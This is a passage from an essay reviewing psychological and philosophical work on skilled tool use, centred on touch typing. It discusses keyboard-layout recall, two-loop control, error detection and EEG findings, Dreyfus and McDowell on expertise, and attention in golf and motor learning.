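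Poor recognition would not have surprised Merleau-Ponty either. He mentions experiments in which people failed to recognise their own hand in a photograph but immediately recognised their own walk on film. He thought that people know the parts of their body by what they do with them, not by how they look. If the keyboard has become part of the typist's bodily space, she may know it in the same way, and a picture of it may be of little use to her.

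Typists may have gaps in their knowledge of the layout from the start, rather than learning all of it and then forgetting. On the usual theory of automatic skills, though, a beginner attends to each step and holds the details in mind, and the awareness fades with repetition. Snyder and colleagues tested this by teaching 24 people who already typed well on an ordinary keyboard to touch-type on a Dvorak keyboard, which has most of its letters in different places. After about two hours of exposure, they could place an average of 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard, which was no different from their knowledge of the ordinary layout they had used for about 12 years.

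Logan concluded, in remarks published by Vanderbilt University, that typists don't know much about what they are doing because they never consciously learn it. That seems too strong. Learning seventeen letters of the Dvorak layout in two hours suggests some conscious learning, even allowing for A and M, which are in the same place on both keyboards. The similar scores for the two layouts also don't show that typists never knew the ordinary one better. A typist could have memorised all 26 letters at school and since forgotten nine, and the Dvorak learners might have reached 26 with more practice. Ruling this out would require testing the same learners repeatedly over months or years. Logan recalls that memorising the keyboard was one of the first assignments in typing classes when he was a boy. He and his colleagues suggest that people now pick up typing informally when they are very young.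 If so, the result may be about how a generation learned to type as much as about skill in general.

If typists lack knowledge of the layout because they don't look at the keys, people who do look should know it better. Logan, Ulrich and Lindsey tested this with 24 typists who used the standard touch-typing fingering and 24 who relied to some degree on hunting and pecking. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much*, everyone in the study had had formal training, including those who hunted and pecked. Both groups typed paragraphs on a normal keyboard, on one with stickers over the letters, and on one inside a box that hid their hands as well.

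The standard touch typists averaged 80 words a minute at about 94% accuracy, and the nonstandard typists 66 words a minute at about 83%. The nonstandard typists got steadily worse as they could see less of the keyboard. NewsChannel 5's *Study Finds Not All Typing Methods Created Equal* gives the nonstandard typists a higher speed, 72 words a minute, falling to 45 when they could not see the keys. But when Logan and his colleagues asked both groups to name the letters on a keyboard, they did equally badly, even though the nonstandard typists had spent years looking at the keys.

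This result fits poorly with the phrase "knowledge in the hands". The nonstandard typists could report the layout no better than the touch typists, yet they could not manage by touch alone. They got some of what they needed by reading the keys as they typed. People who cannot say where the letters are can therefore type in at least two ways, and Merleau-Ponty's description fits only one of them well.

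Logan and his colleagues also think that hunting and pecking builds associations between words, letters, keys and movements, until the motor system can produce the keystrokes from the word alone. This explanation of how people learn to type is much closer to the views of the mechanists Merleau-Ponty argued against than to his own, although in it the word, rather than the single letter, triggers the movement.

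Typists also can't say much about which fingers they use. Aalto University researchers asked them, but needed motion capture to establish which finger pressed which key. Failure to memorise a chart can't explain this, because nobody gave the typists one. They can't describe how they type even though they have made every keystroke themselves.

All of this supports the claim that skilled people can report only part of how they operate a tool. It is much weaker evidence on whether they notice the tool while using it, because Snyder and colleagues tested typists' memory when they were not typing.

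### Keyboards with the keys removed

A typist might not notice the keys because she no longer needs anything from them. If her motor system held a precise enough plan of where the keys are, her fingers could follow it without feedback from the keys. Crump and Logan (2010), in *Warning: This Keyboard Will Deconstruct*, tested this idea by removing the feel of the keys while keeping the layout the same. Skilled typists typed single words and paragraphs on a regular keyboard, on two keyboards with successive layers removed, and on a laser keyboard, which projects a picture of the keys onto a flat surface.

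Every letter was in its usual place, but on average across the three altered keyboards, the typists took 37% longer to make the first keystroke of a word and 120% longer between keystrokes, and their error rate rose by 177%. The longer interval between keystrokes would slow somebody who normally types 86 words a minute to about 39, and somebody who normally makes six errors in a hundred would make nearly 17. Practice did not help, even after 400 trials.

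Crump and Logan argue that a skilled typist's expertise emerges while she interacts with the keys, and isn't something she brings to them complete. They take the altered-keyboard results as evidence against the view that she works from an internal map or plan that needs no feedback, because on that view the alterations should have made no difference.

Some of the slowing probably has more ordinary causes. Fingers cannot rest on a laser keyboard, because the device takes any touch for a keypress, and a keyboard without its keycaps offers smaller targets that are easier to miss. Typists who expect mistakes will also be more careful, which may be why even the first keystroke was late. And a defender of internal maps could say that the map supplies the plan while touch corrects it, in which case the experiment refutes only an extreme version of the theory. But if the typists had merely been unused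 to the new surfaces, they should have improved at least somewhat over 400 trials, as the typists with one key out of place did with practice. The typists on the new surfaces seem to have lacked something that keys normally provide on every stroke, perhaps the feel of their edges and hollows, or the give under the finger.

The altered keyboards are a real version of Kelly's imagined glued mug. In both cases the location is the same, but the thing there has changed and the old movement no longer works properly. Typing on these keyboards also resembles his mimed grasps, because the typists could still aim at the right places but had lost part of what shapes a good keystroke. This supports Merleau-Ponty's claim that the hands' knowledge comes only with bodily effort, though the effort now seems to require a suitable keyboard as well. However, his talk of taking the "space" of the keys into bodily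 space is too narrow, because Crump and Logan left that space unchanged.

The experiment also shows that a typist's fingers depend on what they feel at every stroke, though she finds out how much only when that feeling is gone. A key can therefore be transparent, in the sense that she doesn't notice it, and still contribute more than the letter on the screen. Most keyboards, for example, have a small ridge on the F and J keys so that the index fingers can find their places by touch. A typist may rely on those ridges for years without noticing them.

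## How skilled typing is controlled

A typist's fingers depend on the feel of every key although she hardly notices it, so some process must be using that information without her attention. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, who ran the experiment with the stripped keyboards, think that typing involves two loops, one inside the other. Each loop is a process that compares a result with what should have happened and adjusts. The outer loop turns what the typist means or reads into words, and checks the screen for the right words. The inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks the feel of the fingers and keys. *Hierarchical Control of Cognitive Processes* (2011) gives their fullest account of the theory.

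The outer loop passes only a word to the inner loop. It doesn't specify which finger goes where, and in the theory it has almost no access to how the inner loop determines this.

### One word through both loops

When the ward clerk reaches "night" in her sentence, the outer loop reads the word in the draft and passes it whole to the inner loop. The inner loop then activates the keystrokes for N, I, G, H and T together, with N the most active because it comes first. As her right index finger goes down to N, her right middle finger is already moving towards I and her left index finger towards G. Once she has pressed N, that keystroke drops out and I becomes the most active. Her right index finger then has time to move from N to H while her left hand presses G.

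A typical interkeystroke interval is about 155 milliseconds, or 77 words a minute. At that rate, a typist typing "night" presses I 155 milliseconds after N, G at 310, H at 465 and T at 620. Starting a word takes longer than moving from one key to the next. In Pinet and Nozari's *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback*, typists pressed the first key about 309 milliseconds after the signal to begin, even though they had already heard the word. In running text, the outer loop can read the next word while the inner loop is still typing the current one, so much of that delay adds nothing to the total time.

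If her right index finger lands on J instead of H, the inner loop can detect the misplaced finger, and the next keystroke comes late. The outer loop relies on the screen, and detects the error when she sees "nigjt". By then she has probably typed the T as well, and has to delete both letters to correct the word.

Much of this comes from earlier models. Rumelhart and Norman's *Simulating a Skilled Typist* (1982) describes a computer simulation in which a unit for the word activates a unit for each of its keystrokes. Each keystroke unit inhibits the ones after it, but all of them act on the simulated hands at once, so the fingers start moving toward later letters early. Salthouse (1986) divided copy-typing into four stages: reading a chunk of text, breaking it into letters, converting the letters into movements, and making the movements. According to Scientific American's *The Skill of Typing*,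 overlap between these stages was already a leading explanation of typing speed in 1984. Logan and Crump's main addition is that the two levels detect errors separately, using different evidence.

The division into loops is meant to describe skilled typists. According to *Typing expertise in a large student population*, beginners rely on working memory all the way from planning a word to striking the keys. People who hunt and peck may never fully stop relying on it, which would fit their need to see the keys.

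Skilled typists type words faster than strings of letters that aren't words, and *Non-dominant hand contractions do not facilitate performance under pressure* lists this among the evidence for an automatic inner loop. The difference suggests that typists work in words, because if they chose each letter separately, it should hardly matter whether the letters spelled anything. But words also contain more of the letter pairs that typists have practised, so this finding alone doesn't show that they work in whole words.

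### Typing with one hand's letters

In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*, Logan and Crump (2009) tested more directly how much the outer loop has access to. Before each word, they cued skilled typists to type either the whole word or only the letters that belong to one hand. For "night", the left hand's letters are G and T, and the right hand's are N, I and H. The typists were markedly slower and made more errors when typing only one hand's letters, even though they had fewer keys to press and normally assign letters to the correct hand hundreds of times a minute.

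In a second experiment the same letters appeared in different colours, and the cue told typists which colour to type. This did not disrupt their typing, even though they left out the same letters as before, so neither the gaps nor the broken-up words can explain the trouble with the hand cues. On Logan and Crump's account, the outer loop can use the colour cue to pick out the G and the T and pass them to the inner loop, because colour is visible on the screen. But the inner loop determines which hand types each letter, and the outer loop can detect this only by monitoring the hands. It therefore slows them down to leave time to stop a keystroke by the wrong one.

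A third experiment supports this explanation. The hand cue slowed typists even when they had no keystrokes to hold back, so the slowdown seems to come from monitoring their hands.

The comparison with colour is imperfect, though, because a typist can see a letter's colour at a glance but has to work out whether it belongs to her left hand. She would probably also slow down if told to type only letters from the first half of the alphabet, a rule unrelated to her hands. So the experiment is good evidence that typists can't readily tell which hand types which letter. It is weaker evidence that attending to the hands in itself disrupts typing, a claim that bears on a much wider argument about attention and skill.

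Cañal-Bruland and Schweinberger (2021) report a similar disruption in touch typists who had to type without the left index finger. They typed more slowly and less accurately, whether they were only told not to use the finger or also had it restrained. But in this study they also had to type that finger's letters some other way, and the unfamiliar movements would have slowed them whatever they attended to.

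### Taking the blame for what the screen shows

If the two loops check different things, an experiment should be able to make them give conflicting results. Logan and Crump (2010) did this in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* by changing what typists saw as they typed. According to Scientific American's *Fingers Know When You Type Wrong*, the typists copied 600 five-letter words, one at a time. The computer silently corrected about 45% of their errors before the letters appeared. It also inserted errors on 6% of trials, when the typist had made none.

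When Logan and Crump asked typists whether they had typed a word correctly, the typists largely went by the screen. They tended to take credit for a correct word when they had hit J instead of H but the screen showed "night", and to accept blame for an error when they had typed "night" correctly but the screen showed "nigjt". Logan and Crump call these mistakes illusions of authorship.

Typists usually slow down just after making an error, an effect known as post-error slowing. Across the three experiments, they slowed down after their own errors, including those that the computer had corrected and that they later denied making. They did not slow down after errors that the computer had inserted, even though they accepted responsibility for them.

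The illusions were only partial, as Pinet and Nozari point out, because the typists caught a good proportion of the changes when they could answer that the computer had altered the word. Pinet and Nozari compare the result with an experiment on speech by Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in which people named a colour aloud and sometimes heard a recording of themselves naming a different one. With the best timing, they accepted the substituted word as their own on 68% of trials. Pinet and Nozari judge that typists accepted changes to a similar degree. People seem to find out what they have done partly by observing the result, even with a skill as old as talking.

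Logan and Crump conclude that typists have two error detectors, one sensitive to keystrokes and the other to the screen. But timing might explain the slowing more simply. The next keystroke is due about 155 milliseconds after the error, and the typist may need longer than that to read an unexpected letter. A single detector that received information from the fingers early and from the screen late would therefore produce slowing only after real errors. It would not easily explain why the later information so often overrides the earlier information, which was correct. Whether there are one or two detectors, the information that slows the fingers has little influence on what the typist says.

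Snyder, Logan and Yamaguchi (2015), in *Watch what you type*, removed information instead of falsifying it, so their results don't depend on deceiving the typists. In some conditions the letters did not appear on the screen, and in some a box covered the typists' hands. Without the letters, the typists reported their errors less accurately, but post-error slowing was the same whatever they could see. The theory predicts this pattern.

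Covering the hands did, however, lengthen the intervals between keystrokes, and hiding the letters delayed the first keystroke of a word. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the outer loop makes the inner loop run more cautiously when there is less to see. If so, the outer loop does more than pass down words: it can also set the pace of the keystrokes, though it can't choose which finger makes them.

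Typists' own accounts fit these results. According to *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, both groups of typists surveyed, including those who use all ten fingers, said they relied on the screen more than anything else to detect errors. These self-reports are better evidence of where typists think they look for mistakes than of how they control their fingers, since a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a process that typists cannot report.

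### Typing without seeing the letters

The timing of keystrokes also changes before a typing error occurs. Kalfaoglu and Stafford (2014), in *Performance breakdown effects dissociate from error detection effects in typing*, had touch typists copy 100 sentences that they could not see on the screen as they typed. The wrong keystroke and the one after it were slow. The keystrokes before the error were no slower than usual, but their timing was more erratic, even when the typists did not go on to correct the error. Something had begun to go wrong in the inner loop before the mistake, apparently without the typist doing anything about it.

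Kalfaoglu and Stafford told the typists to correct all their errors, and they corrected about 60% even though they could not see what they had typed. This means the feel of typing can prompt a deliberate act such as pressing backspace, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the theory, in which the outer loop gets information only from the screen.

Pinet and Nozari played words of seven or eight letters to 16 typists, who averaged 86 words a minute, and gave them about two seconds to type each one. When the typists could see their letters, they corrected 42% of their errors. When the screen stayed blank until they had finished, they corrected only 9%. But when asked, before they saw the result, whether they had made an error, they correctly reported 54% of those they had made. They reported an error on only 4% of the words they had typed correctly, so they were not just guessing.

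So a typist can often tell that a word has gone wrong without seeing it, but she may not be able to tell where. To repair "nigjt", she needs to know that the fourth letter is wrong and that she has typed one more since. She can see both on the screen. In Pinet and Nozari's *Using signal detection theory to investigate the role of visual information*, the typists sometimes saw only a mark for each letter, as in a password box. The marks restored a little of what they had lost when the screen was blank. The two-second limit may also have discouraged them from trying to fix words they knew were wrong.

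It isn't clear how the typists knew. Perhaps information about the fingers reaches the outer loop after all, in a coarse form. Or perhaps the typist notices that she hesitated and infers that she made a mistake. The second explanation would leave most of Logan and Crump's theory intact, because the outer loop would still be monitoring the inner loop's output and not its workings. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

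### Two signals in the brain

Pinet and Nozari also recorded the typists' brain activity with EEG, which measures voltages at the scalp. Researchers who study errors have long examined two EEG signals. The error-related negativity, or ERN, appears within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, often even when the person is unaware of the mistake. The error positivity, or Pe, comes a little later and usually appears only when the person is aware of the mistake.

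When the screen was blank, an ERN followed the wrong keystrokes, including those in words that the typists called correct, while a Pe appeared only for errors they reported. When the letters were visible, there was a strong Pe and no clear ERN. The blank-screen result alone would fit the two-loop theory, with the inner loop producing the ERN and the outer loop the Pe. But the fingers feel the same whether or not the screen is on, so an independent inner loop should have produced an ERN in both conditions. Pinet and Nozari cautiously suggest that typists rely less on internal checks when they can see the result. If so, the inner loop's checking is not as separate as the theory says, but this would not explain why post-error slowing in Snyder and colleagues' experiments was the same with and without the letters. The missing ERN is weak evidence either way because it comes from only 16 people.

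An earlier EEG study by Kalfaoğlu, Stafford and Milne, *Frontal Theta Band Oscillations Predict Error Correction and Posterror Slowing in Typing* (2018), is more favourable to the inner loop. Touch typists copied 100 sentences without seeing what they typed. The size of the ERN and the strength of midfrontal theta, a slow rhythm over the front of the head, predicted whether a typist would correct an error and how much she would slow down. The study concludes that input from the inner loop is enough for correction. Pinet and Nozari object that the study selected the brain signal by its activity on corrected errors and then compared corrected errors with the rest, which could have biased the result.

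Duprez, Stokkermans and colleagues (2021), in *Synchronization between keyboard typing and neural oscillations*, tested whether typing synchronises with the midfrontal theta rhythm and falls out of sync when the typist makes an error. Typing did synchronise with brain activity, but not specifically with midfrontal theta, and errors did not affect the synchronisation.

Recent work on errors in general has made the signals harder to interpret. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can be aware of an error without producing an ERN, so the later signal is not simply the next step after the earlier one. *Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips* (Pfister, 2025) links the ERN to cutting the mistaken action short and disputes that it is a sign of detection. If that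 is right, an ERN in a typist may show that an inner loop was already pulling her finger back from the J, rather than that it had detected the error.

Pinet and Nozari object mainly to the theory's separation of the loops, and less to the number of detectors. They had found earlier, from typing errors, that letters influence words as well as words influencing letters. Active letters seem to help activate other words that contain them. If so, choosing a word and spelling it affect each other, rather than being separate steps with a single handover between them. They also found that when the typed word finally appeared, the brain's response was at first the same for errors the typist had reported and errors she had missed. The responses began to differ only after about half a second, and the difference was marginal. They take this as the point at which the results of internal and external checking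 have been combined.

The basic finding of 2010 still holds. Typists' fingers and their reports respond to different things, and any theory with only one error detector has to explain how. But the "two loops" are probably two levels that share some information, with typists' reports depending mostly on what appears on the screen.

### Corrections that typists don't report

According to Logan, the outer loop repairs typing errors, because the typist has to start the word again as a fresh command. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, looked for repairs that typists make without knowing it. They collected nearly 15,000 errors from online participants who typed dictated words and could see the screen. After each word, participants had to say whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected.

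In the first study, typists used backspace in 900 of the words with errors, and in 19% of these they reported no error. The second study made misreporting harder. Typists had to type "yes" or "no" instead of pressing a single key, and those who denied an error after using backspace had to answer a second question about whether they had tried to correct anything. They still denied the error in 10% of the words with errors where they had used backspace, and in 61% of those cases they also denied trying to correct anything.

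The typists might have known about these corrections and forgotten them a second or two later. Pinet and Nozari reply that people usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, but the unreported corrections were, if anything, most common there. Their reply assumes that people forget their own keystrokes the way they forget items on a list, which is plausible but untested. Some of the missing reports are also likely to be ordinary mistakes, since on 825 trials typists said they had tried to correct an error when they had not pressed backspace at all.

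Two other results are harder to explain as noise. When typists didn't report a correction, they had reached the backspace key and pressed the replacement letter slightly faster than in reported corrections, but they were no faster elsewhere in the word. Typists also failed to report 23% of the corrections that produced the right word, compared with 11% of those that did not. This second result looks much like the illusions of authorship. The finished word on the screen is correct, so the typist says she typed it correctly, although Pinet and Nozari note that the error had been clearly visible a moment earlier.

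They propose that the inner loop can make some repairs on its own. When the clerk hits J instead of H, the keystroke for H is still active and is usually the next strongest. An error signal triggers a backspace, H replaces J, and typing continues before she notices. If several letters are competing, settling on one takes longer, and she notices. On this account, typists sometimes press backspace without deciding to, though they usually do decide, since they reported the great majority of their corrections.

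### What a typist decides, and what she can report

The keyboard and the screen are both equipment that the clerk uses all day, but the process she uses to answer questions about her typing has poor access to the keys. She knows which letters she typed mostly from reading them, as someone looking over her shoulder would, and she trusts the screen even when it is wrong and her fingers were right. This explains much of why typists can report so little about a transparent keyboard, including why a typist can better say where a letter is on the keyboard after typing it.

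The two-loop theory is about information, not attention, so it doesn't imply that the clerk's attention is always on the words. The typists who followed the hand cues were presumably attending to their hands, and they did poorly. The theory still supports task focus by explaining how the clerk can focus on the task. When she chooses "night", five keystrokes follow, so she normally has nothing to decide about the keys.

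*Action fluency and conscious intention* reports experiments that examined typists' intentions at the level of words. People typed as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could in a minute, and at certain moments a sound prompted them to say whether they were about to type their next word. They could sensibly answer this, but at normal speed they wouldn't be able to answer the same question about the next letter, because they would have pressed the key before they understood the question.

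The typist can still decide on single letters when she has to. A clerk copying the name of an unfamiliar drug may type it letter by letter, and the outer loop then passes down an X as if it were a whole word. But she still decides to type an X, not to move her left ring finger down a row. She is deciding on smaller units, with no more access to the keyboard's layout than before.

This changes when someone moves a key. Yamaguchi and Logan's typists knew where the displaced key was, but only in the outer loop. The inner loop had no practised movement to that position, and a word doesn't specify where the keys are, so the typist has to supply that instruction herself each time the key comes up. The keystrokes before and after it also slow down, as one would expect if she is holding back her hands to do this.

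## How much thought and attention skilled tool use allows

A clerk who types "night" without planning its keystrokes can still think hard about her message, perhaps searching for a politer way to phrase a request while her fingers finish the word. Yet typists do badly when they have to keep track of which hand is typing. The keyboard therefore seems able to stay transparent while a typist thinks explicitly, as long as she thinks about the words and not the keys. Some philosophers think even this gives thought too large a role in skill, while others think experts can attend to almost anything they do, including the movements of their fingers.

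### Relying on a thing and attending to it

Heidegger held that circumspection guides the carpenter's hand, but he said little about how she is aware of a hammer she isn't attending to. Michael Polanyi addresses this in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), where he observes that someone driving in a nail attends to both the nail and the hammer, but differently. She watches the nail, and feels the head of the hammer strike it rather than the handle pushing against her palm. She still uses the feelings in her palm to guide the next stroke. Polanyi calls her awareness of the nail "focal" and her awareness of the hammer and hand "subsidiary".

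In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) says that a person knows a thing focally by attending to it, and subsidiarily by relying on it to attend to something else. Someone finding her way blindfolded with a stick for the first time feels it jerk against her hand. With practice she learns what the jerks mean, and begins to feel the far end of the stick knocking against things. She still feels the jerks, but now she relies on them to attend to the objects the stick hits. Polanyi describes this in *Logic of Tacit Inference* as attending from one thing to another.

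Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing downhill, in Polanyi's example, is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, though he can't say how he keeps his balance. But people in an experiment learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. So a tool can be transparent to someone who is vividly aware of it, because transparency depends on how she uses that awareness. This describes typists on a normal keyboard better than "not noticing the keys" does, since they rely on the feel of every key.

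Polanyi also thought that focal and subsidiary awareness exclude each other. A pianist who shifts his attention from the piece to his fingers gets confused and may have to stop. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. If you say "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning. Polanyi argued that when we attend exclusively to a thing in itself, we stop relying on it to attend to something else, so we can't do both at once.

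The argument is valid only because of the word "exclusively". A pianist who gives his fingers some of his attention while listening to the piece is still relying on them, and it doesn't follow that he must falter. Polanyi says that complete attention to the elements of a skill would paralyse it and that lesser attention impairs it. The second claim is about people and needs evidence. He also says that nobody can attend to a tool "as a mere object" while using it skilfully. That seems right if it means attending to a hammer as a lump of steel, but a surgeon who checks the angle of her blade is attending to it as a scalpel.

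### Dreyfus's five stages

Dreyfus went further than Polanyi and argued that expert action involves no thought. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages that adults go through when they learn a skill from instruction.

A novice driver follows rules based on things that anyone could recognise, such as shifting into second gear when the car reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses signs that she had to learn from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine. Soon there is too much to take into account, and a competent driver copes by choosing a plan that determines what she can ignore. Because she chose the plan herself, she is shaken if it goes badly. Dreyfus thought that people who avoid this emotional involvement stop improving.

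On a wet bend, the competent driver works out from her speed and the state of the road that she is going too fast. The proficient driver sees it at once, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The expert slows down by the right amount without deliberating. According to Dreyfus, experts normally respond to each situation in a way that has worked before, without solving problems or applying rules, and they need no goal in mind, even an unconscious one.

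Dreyfus supported this with a chess experiment. Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion, had to add up numbers that arrived about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. Dreyfus also cited a study in which Air Force psychologists recorded where flying instructors looked during simulated flights. The instructors taught their pupils a rule for the order in which to scan the instruments and believed they followed it themselves, but their eye movements didn't fit it or any other apparent rule.

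Neither example supports as strong a claim as Dreyfus wants to make. Kaplan was one player with a weaker opponent, and Dreyfus gives no comparison with games Kaplan played without having to add numbers. Even if Kaplan did play as well as ever, this would show that a master can do without deliberation at five seconds a move, but grandmasters with two hours on the clock use most of it. The flying instructors were wrong about their eye movements, much as typists are wrong about where the letters are, but the instructors may still have been thinking about their altitude.

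Dreyfus's stages do fit a typist with one key out of place, since he says an expert who meets something new will "at best, fall back to competence".

### McDowell and the frisbee

In his 2005 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus attacked what he called the "Myth of the Mental". He was arguing against John McDowell, who had claimed in *Mind and World* (1994) that conceptual capacities are at work throughout human perception and action. Dreyfus's favourite counterexample was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who could still make difficult throws that left him no time to think, but began to miss easy throws to first base. Dreyfus concluded that thinking interferes with expertise.

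McDowell replied that he had never said experts deliberate. An action can involve a concept even if the agent doesn't step back and consult it. Someone who catches a frisbee without reflecting has a concept of catching it, and can say that's what she is doing if asked. She doesn't catch it by applying further concepts to the positions of her fingers. McDowell grants that a dog can catch a frisbee too, but thinks only the person's catch is an exercise of rationality. Knoblauch had started thinking about the movements that make up a throw, which he used to make skillfully without thinking about them. That would ruin the throw whether or not his good throws had involved concepts.

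In 2007 Dreyfus apologised for assuming that McDowell took concepts to be general and detached from the situation, a view that McDowell rejects. But he still held that a person fully absorbed in coping is not a subject separate from the situation, so there is no one there to apply even a situation-specific concept. They still disagreed in a 2013 collection of essays on their debate. By then Dreyfus was using the example of a grandmaster playing lightning chess, who may have no reason to give for a move. McDowell thought that such a player at least knows what he is doing, and that this knowledge is already conceptual.

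By that point Dreyfus and McDowell were arguing largely about whether an answer given after an action reveals something that was at work during it. For typing, a little evidence comes from before the action. People typing the names of animals could say whether they were about to type their next word, which favours McDowell at the level of words. The two have nothing to disagree about at the level of keys, because neither supposes that the expert thinks about her fingers, so the keyboard could be transparent on either view.

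### Experts who think while they act

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, defends a much larger role for thought than McDowell's view requires. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she attacks the "just-do-it" principle, which says that experts perform best when they act without thinking about their movements. She holds that experts who are performing well often plan, deliberate, monitor their movements and make a conscious effort, and that this generally doesn't harm their performance. For example, a dancer on stage may attend to the line of her arm because the audience has come to see it.

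Montero reserves the word "expert" for people who have practised almost daily for about ten years in order to improve, and who still want to improve. Most typists don't qualify because, although they have typed for years, few practise to get better, and Montero sets such everyday abilities aside. Her claim about dancers and concert pianists could therefore be true even if the ward clerk is unaware of her keys. Her definition also suggests why they differ, since someone who wants to improve a movement has to find out how she makes it, and a clerk content with 77 words a minute has no reason to.

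Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016), in *Cognition in Skilled Action*, argue that thought sets and adjusts the strategy, while practised automatic processes carry most of it out. They call this meshed control. Thought contributes more as conditions get harder, so a driver may have almost nothing to think about on an empty road but may have to think about her steering in a snowstorm. Both performances are skilled on this view, whereas on Dreyfus's account she would drop back to being merely competent in the snowstorm.

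In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain say that an expert's attention can move very quickly between levels, from strategy down to fine details of movement, so the theory doesn't confine thought to the largest decisions. Their main reason is that elite performers keep meeting things they haven't practised, such as new opponents, injuries and strange weather, which a fixed routine couldn't deal with. This kind of attention is different from the slow, anxious reflection that athletes tend to have in mind when they warn each other against thinking.

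In *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control*, Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues use two case studies of mountain biking to argue that expert riders are aware of several influences on what happens to them, and can tell their own contribution from external factors. A rider who skids needs to know whether she braked too hard or the ground was loose, because the two causes require different corrections next time. She could hardly judge this without some awareness of how the bicycle is behaving. In Polanyi's terms, that awareness can stay subsidiary even if she could describe it in detail.

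Typing is unlikely to involve much thought of this sort, because a desk keyboard is very predictable and the conditions of its use hardly change. Yet habit can prompt thought even there, as when typists who could not see the screen sensed that they had mistyped a word. An account of meshed control therefore has to allow for habit prompting thought as well as thought directing habit.

### Learning jazz piano as an adult

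David Sudnow, an American sociologist, took up jazz piano as an adult and described the process in *Ways of the Hand* (1978). At first he had to look for each chord and place his fingers on it note by note. Later his hand formed the shape of the chord on its way to the keys. Improvising was harder. His teacher gave him scales and runs that fit each chord. He strung them together correctly, but he was always hurrying to get the next one ready before the chord changed, and the result didn't sound like jazz.

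He made progress partly by watching the pianist Jimmy Rowles and copying how he sat and moved. Eventually he could aim for a particular sound and his hand would go to it, and he sang along as he played. He could also look down at his hands without disrupting his playing, though he says it was hardly a look at all.

Sudnow always had something in mind as he played. His attention moved from single keys to ready-made runs, then to the melody he wanted to hear next, and each stopped being a problem once he could rely on it. Dreyfus welcomed Sudnow's book and wrote a foreword to its revised edition, but Sudnow's improvising also fits McDowell's view, since a player who sings the note he is about to play evidently has that note in mind. Polanyi's pianist, who gets confused as soon as he notices his fingers, seems to be either at an earlier stage of learning or attending to his fingers too closely.

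Sudnow's account is one man's recollection of several years, and his reading of Merleau-Ponty may have influenced it. It is nevertheless more useful than most reports of how playing feels, because he could compare his own good and bad playing. His later book *Talk's Body* (1979) compares the piano keyboard with the typewriter keyboard. An improviser has more to think about than a copy-typist working at the same speed, because he chooses the notes as he plays, while the typist's text is already written.

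### Golfers who watch the club

The best-known experiments on whether attention harms a practised skill are in *When paying attention becomes counterproductive* (2002), by Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and two colleagues. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a tone than while attending to each step of their putting. Experienced footballers dribbled through a slalom course better with their right foot when they had a second task. With their weaker left foot they did better when they attended to the dribbling, as novices did with either foot. The same players used both feet, so the difference between feet can't come from some general difference between people who become experts and people who don't.

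Beilock, Carr and two colleagues later repeated the putting experiment on 18 experts and 18 novices. Each golfer took 20 putts in each of two conditions, from 120 to 150 centimetres away, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape. In one condition they said "tone" whenever they heard a particular tone. In the other they tried to keep the club head straight, and said "straight" as it struck the ball. The published test statistics imply that the experts' putts stopped about five centimetres further from the target when they monitored their swing than when they listened for tones, while the novices' putts stopped about three centimetres closer. On ordinary practice putts, the experts had averaged 12 centimetres from the target and the novices 21.

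Listening for tones didn't clearly help the experts, who putted only slightly better than in practice, but monitoring their swing made them putt worse. In a second experiment, with 20 golfers in each group, the experts were more accurate when they had at most three seconds for each putt than when they had unlimited time. The novices were less accurate with the time limit.

These are large effects, but the instruction was strange. Golfers don't normally announce that the club is straight at the moment it meets the ball, and the experimenters, not the golfers, chose which part of the swing to monitor. Short putts on a flat indoor carpet also take little of an expert's attention, so she can spare some for the tones, as meshed control predicts. On a sloping green in the wind, the tones might have made her putting worse.

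Many psychologists have used such results to explain choking, in which a skilled performer does badly under pressure. They think pressure makes her self-conscious, so she tries to control movements that run better automatically. Christensen and colleagues object that the experiments don't directly support this theory and that it doesn't explain why only some performers choke. Telling golfers to watch their swing can show that watching it is harmful, but not that pressure makes anyone watch it. *Choking Under Pressure* describes the rival theory, on which worries about failure and how others will judge her distract the performer. On this theory, the worries take up working memory that she needs for planning, so she chokes because she thinks too little about the task.

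How people train also affects whether they choke under pressure. Scientific American describes how Beilock and Carr taught 54 novices to putt well, some under normal conditions, some with a distracting second task, and some in front of a video camera after hearing that a golf professional would criticise them. Training in front of the camera protected against choking, whereas training with the distracting task did not. The camera group may only have got used to an audience. But if they had learned to putt while attending to themselves, then attention to a movement harms mainly people who have not practised with it.

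### Attending to the body or to the effect

In 1998, Gabriele Wulf studied whether learners should attend to their own movements or to the effects of those movements. People on a ski simulator learned better if they attended to its wheels than to their feet, and people on a balance platform learned better if they attended to markers on the platform. Coaches and physiotherapists now widely recommend this "external focus". The finding sounds like good evidence for transparency, since attention to the effect helps learning and attention to the body hinders it.

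Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, including Wulf, pooled the research in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021). Across 73 studies with 1,824 participants, an external focus improved immediate performance by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. In tests of skill retention after practice, the improvement was 0.58.

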